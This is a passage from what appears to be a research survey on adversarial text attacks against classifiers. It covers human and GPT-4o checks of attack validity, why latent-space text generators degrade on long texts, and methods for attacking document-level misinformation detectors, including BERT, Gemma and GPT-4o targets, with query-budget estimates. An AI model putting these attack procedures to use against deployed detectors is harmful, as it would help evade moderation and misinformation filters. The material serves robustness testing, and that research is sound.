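Morris and colleagues found that the wording of the question affects the meaning check. Readers may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, even when one changed word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues recommend having readers rate their agreement that the changes preserve the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and accepting an average of at least 4. On this scale, TextFooler scored 3.28 and GeneticAttack, an earlier word-substitution attack, scored 2.70. Zhao and colleagues asked about similarity in their pilot study, so their figures of 0.81 and 0.58 may be too high.

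On short film reviews, a tightened version of TextFooler had a success rate of 10.6%, compared with 86.6% for the original. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate only to 11.6%, but removing the limit on how far a replacement word's meaning may differ from the original's raised it to 52.9%. Most of the lost successes therefore depended on loose synonyms rather than bad grammar. Some of those altered reviews may still have kept their label, since the limits apply to meaning, not to the label.

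The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues measured label, meaning and naturalness on the same attacks, so it shows how much an attack's results on the three can differ. The table gives the results for six of the nine word-substitution attacks it covered.

| Texts | Original label kept | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Clarity (1 to 4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.78% | – | 3.44 | 21.43% |
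| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 3.06 | 46.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 2.71 | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 2.72 | 61.5% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 2.34 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 2.64 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 | 2.88 | 55.9% |

CLARE produced the second-clearest texts of the nine attacks, but readers gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. TextFooler and Kuleshov mostly kept the label but aroused more suspicion. BAE and CLARE both use a language model to choose words that fit the context, but a word can fit and still reverse the sentiment, as when "slow" replaces "quick" in "the service was quick". A trained generator also learns what fits, so anyone testing one should worry more about changed labels than about clumsy sentences.

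Changing more words had no measurable effect on how often texts kept their label, but it made them less clear and more suspicious. Limiting the number of changes is therefore a poor substitute for checking the label.

Automatic grammar checking also doesn't reliably match readers' judgements. In the survey, participants saw newly introduced errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. As the number of altered words rose, the checker found more errors and people reported fewer. Morris and colleagues prefer automatic checking to human judgement because grammar follows rules, but Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that such tools can't replace readers. A checker is adequate for counting rule violations, but not for predicting what readers will notice.

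To build the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods, including T3 with shifts to the root vector, to five standard language tasks, such as sentiment and entailment. Five annotators labelled each candidate, and only about 10% of candidates passed the requirement that at least four annotators agree on the original label.

The strict rule explains only part of this. If five readers each had an 88.78% chance of giving the original label, the survey's rate for unaltered texts, about 90% of texts would pass. At 71.86%, the survey's average for altered texts, about 57% would. A second reason may be how the benchmark chose its candidates. Wang and colleagues kept only sentences that misled three different models, and a sentence whose correct label has changed is especially likely to do that. The 10% is therefore not a typical validity rate for any one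 attack, and certainly not for generators, which supplied few of the candidates. It does show how few valid sentences can remain when a tester selects for success against several models before having people read the results.

Better attacks preserve the original label more often, but many of their texts still lose it. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* describes a word-substitution attack designed to be hard to notice. In its human evaluation, a majority of readers chose the original label for 77.78% of the texts.

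### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of sentences is slow, so researchers increasingly give the job to a language model. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) offered early support for this by reporting that people and GPT-4 picked the same attack as the most natural. That result doesn't show that the two would agree about a particular sentence.

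*LBA* uses GPT-4o for two separate checks, whether the altered text keeps its correct label and whether GPT-4o "fully understood" it. These are the results for its own attack on BERT:

| Texts | GPT-4o accuracy on originals | Label kept after the attack | Fully understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 91.5% | 66.20% | 38.03% |
| News items | 89.4% | 87.43% | 15.51% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.67% | 32.41% |
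| Long film reviews | 93.3% | 91.88% | 67.95% |

GPT-4o identified the topic of the altered news items almost as often as that of the originals, but it fully understood fewer than one in six of the altered items. A few names or technical terms are often enough to identify the topic of a damaged news item. The last column has no comparable figure for unaltered texts, so we can't tell how much of the lost understanding is due to the attack.

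GPT-4o's label judgements look close to human ones. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts per attack and dataset, and gave the correct label to 70.4% of the short film reviews from this attack and 90.6% of the long ones. Across five attacks, the human and GPT-4o averages differ by at most about four points. However, the volunteers read texts from attacks with a larger query budget, so the two sets of figures come from different sentences.

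A judge also seems most likely to be wrong about sentences whose label is ambiguous, and attacks produce many of these. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a set of conversations, and a language model judge agreed with them more when they agreed more with each other. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On those, the judge scored 0.93 when it chose between two labels but 0.63 when it used a graded scale. These texts were not adversarial, so the pattern may not carry over to attacks.

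The judge is also a classifier, so an adversarial sentence may mislead it too. The attacks tested in *LBA* changed the label given by a GPT-4o model for 72% of short film reviews. If the judge makes the same mistake as the target, it will wrongly indicate that the sentence's true label has changed, and the tester will discard a genuine adversarial sentence. Discarding the sentences that expose a weakness common to both models makes the target look more robust than it is.

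Judges of meaning can also be too lenient. In *From Insight to Exploit*, language models gave high similarity scores to texts that had lost most of the original's content and to texts that contained invented events.

These results support using a language model to discard obvious failures and rank the rest for human readers, but not reporting its judgments as a measure of validity unless the tester has compared them with human labels on a sample of the same generated texts.

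### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines the more careful parts of these studies.

1. Draw a random sample from the texts that misled the target, before any selection by hand. A few hundred is enough for a margin of about five points.
2. Add about as many unaltered texts of the same kind and length, and shuffle the two sets. Dyrmishi and colleagues did this in the part of their questionnaire that showed texts one at a time, and kept the originals of the altered texts out of that mix. In the T3 study, Wang and colleagues had 533 crowdworkers do the classifier's task on both kinds of text. Without such controls, ordinary disagreement about reviews looks like damage from the attack.
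3. If the generator starts from existing sentences, add some that it has encoded and decoded without any shift. Their rejection rate shows how much of the damage comes from the autoencoder.
4. Have at least three people, and preferably five, label each text on its own. They shouldn't know which texts are generated, which label the tester intended or what the target predicted. Allow "can't tell" as an answer, and fix the number of votes a text needs before looking at the results.
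5. Next, ask the same readers how clear the text is and whether a person wrote it. Crowdworkers rated the NUTS triggers for naturalness alone, which left the label open.
6. Only then show the text beside its original and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Readers who see the original earlier will tend to copy its label. For text written from scratch, skip this step, as there is no original.
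7. Report the rejection rate for each check, for generated texts and controls separately, together with the share of texts that passed all the checks. Multiplying the separate pass rates would assume independence again. Give the number of readers, the voting rule and the margin of error, and count rejected texts as failures when stating the attack's success rate.

The cost of human evaluation is moderate. Dyrmishi and colleagues paid crowdworkers £3 each to judge ten texts individually and four more beside their originals. At that rate, having five people read each of 100 generated texts and 100 controls would cost about £300.

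## Why quality falls as texts get longer

Most of the generated texts described so far are phrases or single sentences. Some researchers limited the length before training, and others started from short material.

| Method | Material | Length |
|---|---|---|
| NUTS | Trigger phrases placed before an existing text | 3, 5 or 8 words |
| Random latent-space search | SNLI sentences | At most 10 words |
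| ARAE | SNLI sentences, reviews, questions and answers | "Short sentences", under 15 words in one experiment |
| CAT-Gen | Amazon reviews | At most 25 tokens |
| Spam rewriting with REINFORCE | Enron emails | Cut to 30 tokens |
| ARAE and AAE with Transformer parts | News sentences | At most 50 subword tokens, 23 words on average |
| T3 | A sentence added to an existing paragraph | One sentence |
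| VAE trained to attack | Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB reviews | No stated limit |

### Lengths that failed and lengths nobody tried

Most of these limits show only that nobody tried longer texts. Wong cut the emails because training takes more computation as the text gets longer and the vocabulary gets larger. Wang and colleagues filtered longer reviews out of the CAT-Gen data, and Zhao, Dua and Singh set a limit of 10 words, but neither group gives a reason. NUTS and T3 attack longer texts, but a person wrote nearly all the words in them, so the generator never had to keep a paragraph coherent.

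Gagnon-Marchand and colleagues report the clearest failure on longer text. They trained ARAE and the related AAE on news sentences. ARAE's output collapsed into crime reports beginning "A man", and one of the AAE's printed samples is a single full stop. Self-BLEU measures such repetition by comparing each generated sentence with all the others, and a lower score means more variety. On five-word sequences, ARAE scored 0.653 and its Transformer version scored 0.226. ARAE still had the best ordinary BLEU scores of the four models, because stock phrases from crime reports also occur in real news.

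Gagnon-Marchand and colleagues think the length and elaborate structure of the sentences probably caused the collapse. That is plausible, but news also covers far more subjects and names than descriptions of everyday scenes do. The Transformer versions were trained on the same sentences and repeated themselves much less, so 23 words is not a fixed limit for this kind of model. Isolating the effect of length would require training the same model on the same texts cut to, say, 10, 30 and 100 words, which neither Gagnon-Marchand and colleagues nor the original ARAE team did.

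Ren and colleagues found almost the same validity and log-loss per word on IMDB reviews, which average more than 200 words, as on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which are mostly single sentences. This could be evidence that quality doesn't fall with length, but they don't report how long the generated texts were. The only rewrite of an IMDB review they print has about 50 words. If the generator mostly wrote texts of that length, the experiment provides little evidence about full reviews.

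These methods also make mistakes on short sentences, and greater length makes the problem worse. The CAT-Gen paper shows output from the GAN-based search of Zhao, Dua and Singh in which "two friends waiting for a family together" became "the two workers are married".

### Text GANs and ordinary language models

An ordinary language model learns only to predict the next word, without a discriminator or a latent vector. On short SNLI sentences, such a model was more fluent than ARAE but covered the real data slightly less well (reverse perplexity 90.6 against 82.2, where lower is better). A language model that Zhao, Kim and colleagues trained on real sentences scored 27.4 on the same test, so both sets of generated sentences were poor substitutes for real ones. An AAE with a fixed bell curve scored 980, so severe repetition can occur even in short sentences.

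ARAE's small lead in coverage is weaker evidence than it looks. A language model has a temperature setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. Raising the temperature makes the output more varied but less fluent, so a fair comparison has to cover a range of settings. Caccia, Caccia and colleagues (2018) did this in *Language GANs Falling Short* and found that ordinary language models outperformed the text GANs they tested across the whole range of quality and diversity. The ARAE comparison gives only one result for each model, so at a higher temperature the language model might have matched ARAE's coverage and still been more fluent.

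Claims that GANs can write long texts also depend on what "long" means. In *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017) presented LeakGAN, whose discriminator passes internal features to the generator while the text is still incomplete, so the generator gets feedback before the final score. They describe texts of more than 20 words as long. Twenty words is the length of a sentence rather than a paragraph, and about as long as the news sentences on which ARAE collapsed.

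Ordinary language models show that neural networks can write longer text fluently. The difficulty comes from controlling the whole text through one vector, or from training the generator on a discriminator's score. An attacker can't simply switch to an ordinary language model, because the search works by shifting a vector, and an ordinary language model doesn't generate its text from a single vector.

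### One vector for the whole text

The vector has the same size however long the text is, so the longer the text, the less space there is for each word. A perplexity of 27.4 corresponds to log₂ 27.4 ≈ 4.8 bits of information per word. At that rate, a 10-word sentence contains roughly 48 bits and a 200-word text roughly 955. Real reviews would need more bits per word, since they are less predictable than descriptions of everyday scenes.

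The raw storage is ample. A hundred numbers, stored at the usual 32 bits each, take up 3,200 bits. But a search needs a decoder that tolerates small changes to those numbers, and tolerance uses up capacity. If each of d numbers follows a standard bell curve and the decoder must recover the text despite random noise of standard deviation σ in every number, the vector can carry at most

d · log₂(1/σ) bits.

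For n words at b bits each, the noise can therefore be no larger than

σ = 2^(−nb/d).

With 100 numbers, this gives a tolerance of about 0.72 per number for 10 words and 0.0013 for 200 words. A random shift of that size in each number typically has a length √100 = 10 times as large, or 7.2 and 0.013. The adversaries that Zhao, Dua and Singh found for their weakest classifier were an average distance of 0.12 away. In a space that stored 200 words exactly, that distance would be about nine times the 0.013 that the decoder could tolerate.

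This is a best case for exact recovery, and real autoencoders fall short of it. A tester may be satisfied with a paraphrase, which requires less information. Still, the allowed noise shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer, unless the vector grows too. With a vector of 1,000 numbers instead of 100, the allowed noise for a 200-word text rises to about 0.52.

Early VAEs stored far less in their vectors than the vectors could hold, and in the extreme case, posterior collapse, they stored almost nothing. Even when Bowman and colleagues gave the decoder no previous words, the KL term reached only 15 nats, or about 22 bits. At 4.8 bits per word, that is enough for fewer than five words.

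The decoder also has to keep using the vector to the end of the text. ARAE's decoder receives it again at every word. Ren and colleagues' decoder receives the vector and the requested class only once, as its starting state, which it then updates after each word. By the end of a 200-word review, that information must have survived about 200 updates, while the most recent words are always directly available. Such a decoder can easily continue from the last few words and drift away from the subject or the sentiment it is supposed to express.

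Smoothing the latent space also reduces how much content the model preserves. Zhao, Kim and colleagues measured this by rewriting short reviews with the opposite sentiment. A plain autoencoder's rewrites had a BLEU overlap of 37.28 with the originals, while ARAE's had 31.15 with a weight of 1 on the adversarial term and 20.18 with a weight of 10. Changing the sentiment necessarily removes some overlap, and the more heavily regularized versions changed it more often. But they also kept less of the original text, and a long review has more content that can be lost.

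### Is the limit capacity or the shape of the space?

The best evidence against a hard limit on capacity comes from Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They kept a trained language model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to find an input vector that made the model reproduce a given text. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose input vectors have 4,096 numbers, they recovered a text of 1,568 tokens, many times longer than anything in the table above.

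If each token needs about five bits, the whole text needs roughly 7,800 bits, or two bits per number in the vector. That could leave a noise tolerance of about 0.27 by the formula above. So a vector of this size could in principle hold over a thousand tokens and still withstand small shifts.

The method of Kuratov and colleagues isn't designed to produce such a space, though, because it optimizes each vector for one text. It doesn't reward similar texts for having similar vectors or require a slightly shifted vector to decode to a related text. Exact recovery shows that the vector can store the text, but a tester would have to decode nearby vectors to find out whether the search can use them.

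The noise tests in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* suggest that a model can store a text well even if few nearby points in its encoding space decode to usable variants. One of the paper's models tolerated noise well, but only a narrow range of shifts was useful for an attack.

The limiting factor therefore seems to depend on the model. A vector of 100 numbers holds too little information for a decoder to recover a paragraph exactly and also tolerate much noise. For a vector of several thousand numbers, the more likely obstacle is the shape of the space, since nearby vectors may not decode to similar texts.

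### Word errors accumulate

Even an accurate decoder rarely reproduces a long text without a mistake. If it gets each word right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, its chance of reproducing a text of n words correctly is 0.98ⁿ.

| Length | Chance of no errors | Expected number of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 82% | 0.2 |
| 30 words | 55% | 0.6 |
| 200 words | 2% | 4 |

To recover 200 words intact as often as this decoder recovers 10, it would need to get 99.9% of words right.

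ARAE's figures support the same conclusion. In the test with no swapped words, its decoder typically gave the exact original sentence a probability of about 11%. If the loss per word stayed the same, the probability for a text three times as long would be about 0.14%. For the plain autoencoder, the probability would fall from 35% to about 4%.

Errors aren't independent, because the decoder chooses each word based on its own earlier words, including the wrong ones. In training, it sees the correct earlier words instead, a mismatch that Gagnon-Marchand and colleagues call exposure bias. If per-word accuracy drops from 98% to 90% after the first error and never recovers, the expected number of errors in a 10-word sentence rises only from 0.2 to about 0.27. In a 200-word text it rises from 4 to about 16, because the first error comes around word 50 on average and lowers accuracy for the rest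 of the text.

A wrong word in a long review may not change the label, because the review usually expresses its sentiment more than once. In *LBA*, long film reviews kept their label after an attack far more often than short ones, as judged by GPT-4o. Length can therefore protect the label while making the rest of the text worse. This protection is weaker if the label depends on a single detail, such as the date of an event or whether a contract allows cancellation.

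### One score for a whole text

A discriminator gives a finished text a single score. In a 10-word text, that score provides the generator with some information about what went wrong. But a low score for a 200-word text could reflect a grammatical error in the first sentence, a contradiction in the eighth, or the style of the whole text.

When a generator is trained by reward, as in Wong's spam experiment, every word in a text receives the same reward. Suppose each word adds a small, independent amount to that reward. Training then has to separate each word's contribution from the random variation in all the others. The variance grows in proportion to the number of words, so in this simple model a 200-word text needs about 20 times as many samples as a 10-word text. Wong's generator collapsed within a few passes through the data even at 30 tokens, although its reward also had other faults.

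De Rosa and Papa (2022) describe a common way to get earlier feedback in *A Survey on Text Generation using Generative Adversarial Networks*. After each word, the program completes the unfinished text several times at random, submits the completed versions to the discriminator and averages their scores. With N completions per word, a text of T words requires the generator to produce

N · T(T − 1)/2

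extra words. With 16 completions, that is 720 words for a 10-word sentence and 318,400 for a 200-word text. The text is 20 times longer, but the work is about 440 times greater. The estimates for early words are also noisy, because most of each completed text consists of random later words.

Gumbel-Softmax avoids these completions by giving each position its own gradient, but the gradients still come from one overall score. Ren and colleagues' discriminators receive the text as a fixed-size matrix and pass it through a simple feed-forward network, which has separate weights for each position. If the network learns to detect a contradiction between words 5 and 50, it doesn't automatically detect the same one between words 6 and 51. Longer texts contain many more such pairs, so learning to detect contradictions requires far more examples.

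Longer texts can also be too easy for the discriminator to recognize as generated. If 2% of generated words contain a recognizable error, about 18% of 10-word texts contain at least one, compared with 98% of 200-word texts. A good discriminator can then reject almost every long text with confidence. De Rosa and Papa explain that the original generator loss, log(1 − D), becomes flat when the discriminator's score D is close to zero, so the generator has little gradient to learn from. Ren and colleagues use a loss of this form. Training the generator to maximize log D instead gives a stronger gradient, but it doesn't identify which of the 200 words to change.

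ARAE avoids this problem because its critic scores the vectors instead of the decoded text. But this means the critic can score two vectors as equally realistic even when one decodes to a coherent paragraph and the other to a paragraph that contradicts itself.

### One shift can change every sentence

A latent-space attack relies on small shifts in the latent vector causing small changes in the text. But when one vector controls the whole text, a shift can alter the probability of every word. Zhao, Kim and colleagues found it hard to change one thing without changing the rest, even in short sentences.

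"Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders" generated a million sentences with its model, ARAE, and used a parser to find each sentence's main verb, subject and modifier. To change a verb to "walking", it subtracted the average vector of sentences with the old verb and added the average vector of sentences whose main verb was "walking". It then decoded each shifted vector 100 times and counted a success if at least one result had the desired change. Success rates for six such changes ranged from 70% to 92%. On average, 67% to 80% of the words in the output also appeared in the original, whereas replacing one word in a 10-word sentence would leave 90%.

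One example reported as successful turns "The jewish boy is trying to stay out of his skateboard" into a sentence about a man and his horse, although the shift was meant to change only "boy" to "man". In a paragraph, a similar side effect could turn the skateboard into a horse in one sentence but not in the next.

The effect on the label depends on the task. Suppose a shift in the vector leaves each sentence of a 10-sentence review suitable for its original label with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. If all ten sentences have to remain suitable, the review keeps its label only 35% of the time. If six are enough, as might be true for sentiment, it keeps its label 99.8% of the time. But the sentences aren't independent, because they all depend on the same vector. A shift towards negative sentiment may make most of them more negative at once. In that case, the repetition that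 protects a long review from scattered word errors no longer helps.

Facts are harder to preserve in longer texts because later sentences often depend on earlier ones. If a shift changes a hotel's location from the beach to the mountains, every mention of swimming in the sea has to change too. The reconstruction loss rewards predicting the correct words in training texts, but it has no separate term for consistency after a shift.

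### What the failures look like

Repetition is the easiest failure to notice within a text. One of the AAE's news samples contains "US US markets on Wednesday as US stocks rose to a US dollar". ARAE produced a sentence about "an alleged assault and assault for allegedly assaulting him to death".

Topic drift often happens where a familiar phrase can continue in several ways. The Transformer version of the AAE generated a report of a man "found guilty of two counts of driving under the influence of a semi-final". Each short stretch is plausible, but the subject changes from a court case to sport before the sentence ends. A paragraph has many more places where this can happen.

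Contradictions can appear in very short sentences, as in ARAE's "The Two boys in glasses are all girl". The longer news sentences also contain faulty references. One mentions "the two-year-old girl" and then refers to "several of them", so a reader can't tell how many victims there were. Such mistakes matter a great deal if the target classifier has to compare facts, but may not affect a classifier that only identifies the topic.

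Models get names wrong because most names are rare in the training data and can't be inferred from the surrounding words. The Transformer version of ARAE generated "PSV Ethanolve", perhaps a garbled form of the Dutch football club PSV Eindhoven. It built words from smaller pieces, so it could invent names that look real. The Transformer version of the AAE generated "the city of Caterpillar", but Caterpillar is a machinery company.

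Ren and colleagues' rewrite of an IMDB review shows several of these failures in about 50 words. The original reviewer had read a novel by Isabel Allende and disliked the film version. In the rewrite, "read the novel" becomes "love the book", the reviewer seems to have "read" the film instead of seeing it, and a general reference to the author appears to replace Allende's name. TextCNN classified the rewrite as positive with 94% confidence, but the review still ends with "i think it sucks", so most people would probably call it negative. If so, it is a successful adversarial example for sentiment, even though it has lost much of its sense.

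## Producing adversarial paragraphs and documents

Someone testing a classifier that reads whole articles can change one sentence and leave the rest alone, or use a generative model that gives each sentence its own vector. They can also have a pretrained language model rewrite the text, guided by the classifier's answers. None of these methods relies on one small vector to control several hundred words.

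### How length affects an attack

Long texts are not necessarily harder to attack. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) built the BODEGA benchmark from four misinformation tasks: recognizing propaganda in single sentences, checking claims against evidence, detecting Twitter threads that start from a rumour, and identifying articles from strongly partisan news sources. They ran eight attacks against four classifiers: a recurrent network, BERT and two sizes of Google's language model Gemma.

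The table shows the results, with no limit on queries, for BERT-ATTACK, a word-substitution attack that did best on most tasks. The average lengths come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), which reused the benchmark.

| Texts | Average length | Label changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda sentences | 24 words | 72% | 76 |
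| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 83% | 153 |
| Twitter threads | 320 words | 62% | 860 |
| News articles | 709 words | 90% | 910 |

BERT-ATTACK changed the label of more articles than sentences, but it needed 12 times as many queries for the articles. The attack in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) also needed more queries for longer texts, 943 for fake-news articles against 154 for short news items. It changed only 0.9% of the words in the articles, compared with 8.6% in the short items. The attack replaces single words with synonyms, although Waghela and colleagues describe it as working across sentences, paragraphs and documents. Its results therefore don't show that a generator can write long texts.

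The threads were harder to attack than the articles. A manual check suggests this is because an article repeats its message, while the replies in a thread often drift to other subjects, so changing one word in the first post can change what the thread is about. For each task, Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 altered texts that their automatic score ranked highest. In 13 of the 20 articles, the damage was limited to a few unimportant sentences. Only one article had changed so much that its original label might no longer apply, compared with eight threads. Typical results are probably worse, since these were the highest-scoring ones.

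### Changing one sentence and putting it back

If altering one sentence in a document is enough, the generator never has to write anything longer than a sentence. A latent-space search can then work on the document as follows.

1. Find out how much of the document the classifier reads.
2. Mask each sentence in turn, submit the document and record how far the classifier's confidence falls.
3. Take the sentence with the largest fall. Encode it, shift its vector, decode the result and put the new sentence in place of the old one.
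4. Submit the whole document. Try other shifts until the label changes or the budget for this sentence runs out.
5. If the label hasn't changed, keep the version that lowered the confidence most and move on to the next sentence.

The first step matters because the BODEGA classifiers accept at most 512 tokens, or roughly 390 English words at about 1.3 tokens per word. If a classifier cuts off the rest, it never processes nearly half of an average article in the benchmark, and changes there have no effect. The limit also explains why step 2 masks sentences instead of deleting them. Deleting an early sentence would bring later text into the input, and the confidence might change for that reason alone.

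The random search of Zhao, Dua and Singh takes about 1,300 queries to find an adversary for one sentence against a weak classifier. Searching near every sentence of a 20-sentence document would take 26,000 queries. Ranking the sentences first takes 20 queries, but reduces the total to 1,320 if searching near the top-ranked sentence is enough, or 3,920 if the search has to cover the top three. Przybyła and colleagues estimate that social media platforms allow a user between 10 and 100 posts a day. At 50 a day, 26,000 queries would take 520 days, and 1,320 would take almost four weeks.

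Even these figures may be too low. In a document, the other 19 sentences still support the original label, so the search may have to move further from the original sentence than it would for that sentence alone.

Ranking can also use more queries than it saves. BERT-ATTACK uses one query per word to rank the words. When Przybyła and colleagues limited it to 50 queries, it ran out on every article and changed no labels. A version that took the words in random order changed the label of 18.5% of articles, averaged over the four classifiers. On single sentences, both versions changed about 40% of labels. Ranking whole sentences takes fewer queries, but a 709-word article with 20 words per sentence has about 35 sentences, so the ranking would still use most of a 50-query budget.

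A tester who sees only the predicted label learns little from step 2, because masking one sentence out of 20 seldom changes the label. The tester can instead use a substitute classifier to rank the sentences, or take them in random order.

TREPAT, an attack by Przybyła and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that rewriting a small passage can be enough to change a text's label. It gets its new wording from a language model instead of a latent space. A simple version changed the label of about 30% of articles within 50 queries. In those articles, it altered only about 2% of the characters, about the length of one short sentence.

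The new text often doesn't fit its surroundings because the model wrote it without seeing them. TREPAT sometimes cuts a sentence at a dash or a comma. In a sentence about the *Guardian*, it replaced "rowed back" with "it revised", although the part before the dash already had a subject. The language model probably added "it" because its fragment had no subject. Przybyła and colleagues present this as a successful edit, but a careful reader would notice the extra word. They also found that fragments shorter than 60 characters lost their meaning when rewritten, so TREPAT doesn't cut sentences into pieces shorter than that.

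Changing one sentence can also break its connection to the next. Suppose a hotel review says "The pool was closed. It reopened on our last day." If the search changes the first sentence to "The pools were closed", the "it" in the second no longer refers to anything. Sentences whose nouns aren't referred to again are safer to change. The tester can also measure the perplexity of the following sentence before and after the change. A sharp rise suggests that the two sentences no longer fit together, though this check can miss a contradiction if both are fluent.

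### Giving each sentence its own vector

A hierarchical autoencoder builds up its representation of a document in stages. In the model of Li, Luong and Jurafsky (2015), in *A Hierarchical Neural Autoencoder for Paragraphs and Documents*, one LSTM reads the words of each sentence and produces a sentence vector. A second LSTM reads the sentence vectors and produces a vector for the whole document. The decoder reverses this, generating a vector for each sentence and then the words. (This Li is not the one behind Optimus.)

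They trained the model on about 340,000 hotel reviews, averaging 125 words each, and about 500,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 133. At the speed they report, seven passes through the hotel reviews would take three to six days on one GPU of the time. They conclude that the model's reconstructions preserve syntax, meaning and coherence.

To measure coherence, they check whether the sentences stay in order. They match each output sentence to the most similar input sentence and calculate

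L = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ |(j − i) − (j′ − i′)|.

N is the number of output sentences, i and j are the positions of two of them, and i′ and j′ are the positions of the matching input sentences. The sum covers every pair. If all sentences keep their order, L is 0. If the last two of three sentences swap places, the three pairs contribute 1, 1 and 2, and L is 4/3. A tester could use L to check whether shifting a document vector has scrambled a paragraph. L doesn't detect contradictions, though, because contradictory sentences can still be in the right order.

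In one version of the model, the decoder also uses the vectors of the input sentences. This is meant to help it reproduce the text, but it makes the document vector less useful for an attack, because the decoder can take the original content from the sentence vectors. The tester would probably have to shift those as well.

Text VAEs have also become hierarchical. Shen, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Generating Long and Coherent Text with Multi-Level Latent Variable Models* that most earlier text VAEs generated at most about 20 words. In their decoder, one LSTM turns the paragraph's latent vector into a series of plan vectors, one for each sentence. A second LSTM then writes each sentence and receives its plan vector again at every word, so the plan's influence doesn't weaken as the sentence goes on.

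A second version of their VAE has two latent vectors, z₁ and z₂, and is designed to reduce posterior collapse. The decoder writes from z₁. The KL term becomes

E[KL(q(z₁ | x) ‖ p(z₁ | z₂))] + KL(q(z₂ | x) ‖ p(z₂)),

where the average in the first part is over vectors z₂ drawn from the region for the paragraph x. Only z₂ has to stay close to the fixed bell curve. The model learns where z₁ should lie for each z₂, so z₁ can carry more information without a large penalty. Shen and colleagues report a larger KL term than in an ordinary VAE, which indicates that the vectors do carry more.

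They also report that the hierarchical model generates less repetitive and more coherent text. In one sample from the ordinary VAE, a shop owner is "very nice and friendly" and then "really nice and friendly" in the next sentence. The hierarchical model's review of a nail salon stays on its subject for several sentences and contrasts a nice stylist with a rude employee. But another of its reviews praises the service and friendly staff of "a place to get some good music" and never makes clear what kind of place it is.

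This model still encodes the whole paragraph as one vector, so shifting that vector can change every sentence. To limit the change, a tester could shift only one sentence's plan vector, just before the word-level decoder uses it. The other sentences would stay the same because their plans would not change, but they also couldn't adapt to the new sentence.

The model in *Long and Diverse Text Generation with Planning-based Hierarchical Variational Model* (2019) lets later sentences adapt to earlier ones. It draws a separate latent vector for each sentence, and each vector depends on the ones before it. If an attack changed the third sentence, the first two would stay the same and the model could adjust the later ones, but the change may then spread through the rest of the document. Changing a sentence near the end is therefore safer, as long as the classifier's input extends that far.

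Using a separate vector for each sentence also provides more space to encode a long text. For a 200-word text of ten sentences, ten vectors of 100 numbers each could tolerate as much noise as a single vector of 1,000 numbers. Separate vectors would also make it easier to confine a shift to one sentence.

These models were designed to reconstruct or write text, and their papers evaluate them for that purpose, so their advantages for attacking a classifier are inferred from their structure. Newer autoencoders with several vectors per text, such as Cosmos, might also be used for an attack, but a tester would first need to check whether changing one vector affects only one part of the text.

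### Rewriting by a language model

A rewriting attack doesn't have to search a latent space. An early example is SCPN, an encoder-decoder model for paraphrasing sentences that Iyyer and colleagues published in 2018. It was trained on examples made by machine translation between English and Czech. SCPN generates paraphrases and tries them without using the classifier's scores as a guide. In the BODEGA tests, this took about 12 queries per text.

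There, it changed the label of 54% of the propaganda sentences and 82% of the news articles, but the second figure is misleading. BODEGA also measures how similar the characters of the two texts are:

1 − (number of single-character edits) / (length of the longer text).

SCPN's average score was 0.02 on the articles and 0.48 on the propaganda sentences. A text cut to 2% of its length needs edits for at least the missing 98%, so it can score at most 0.02. The article score therefore suggests that SCPN usually reduced a 709-word article to about one sentence, as one might expect from a model made for paraphrasing sentences.

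More recent attacks use general-purpose language models and give them feedback. *From Insight to Exploit* describes one such attack, Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec), which needs only the target's predicted label. Each round has four steps.

1. One language model explains why the target probably chose its label.
2. A second model turns the explanation into instructions for changing the text.
3. A third model rewrites the text.
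4. A fourth model rates how similar the result is to the original, and the target classifies it.

If the label stays the same or the similarity is too low, the next round uses that information. The attack stops after eight unsuccessful rounds. A cheaper version, Static Deceptor (StaDec), leaves out the first two steps and gives the rewriting model the same instructions each time. With GPT-4o, DyDec cost about $0.07 per text and StaDec about $0.015.

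When GPT-4o was also the target, DyDec's success rate ranged from 47% on a spam dataset to 97% on hate speech. StaDec was about as successful on most datasets but reached only 25% on spam text messages, compared with DyDec's 52%. An older attack that asks a language model for fixed kinds of change, such as typos and synonyms, succeeded on at most about 1% of the texts in any dataset.

Some of these successes may not be adversarial sentences. According to the paper, the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often became less aggressive, and the rewritten spam often lost its links and phone numbers. If a comment is no longer hateful, the classifier is right to change its label. This could also explain why all the successful hate-speech rewrites also worked on another classifier not used in the attack. When StaDec rewrote spam with Llama-3-70B, the messages were often much shorter than the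 originals, which may partly explain why it outperformed DyDec in that setting.

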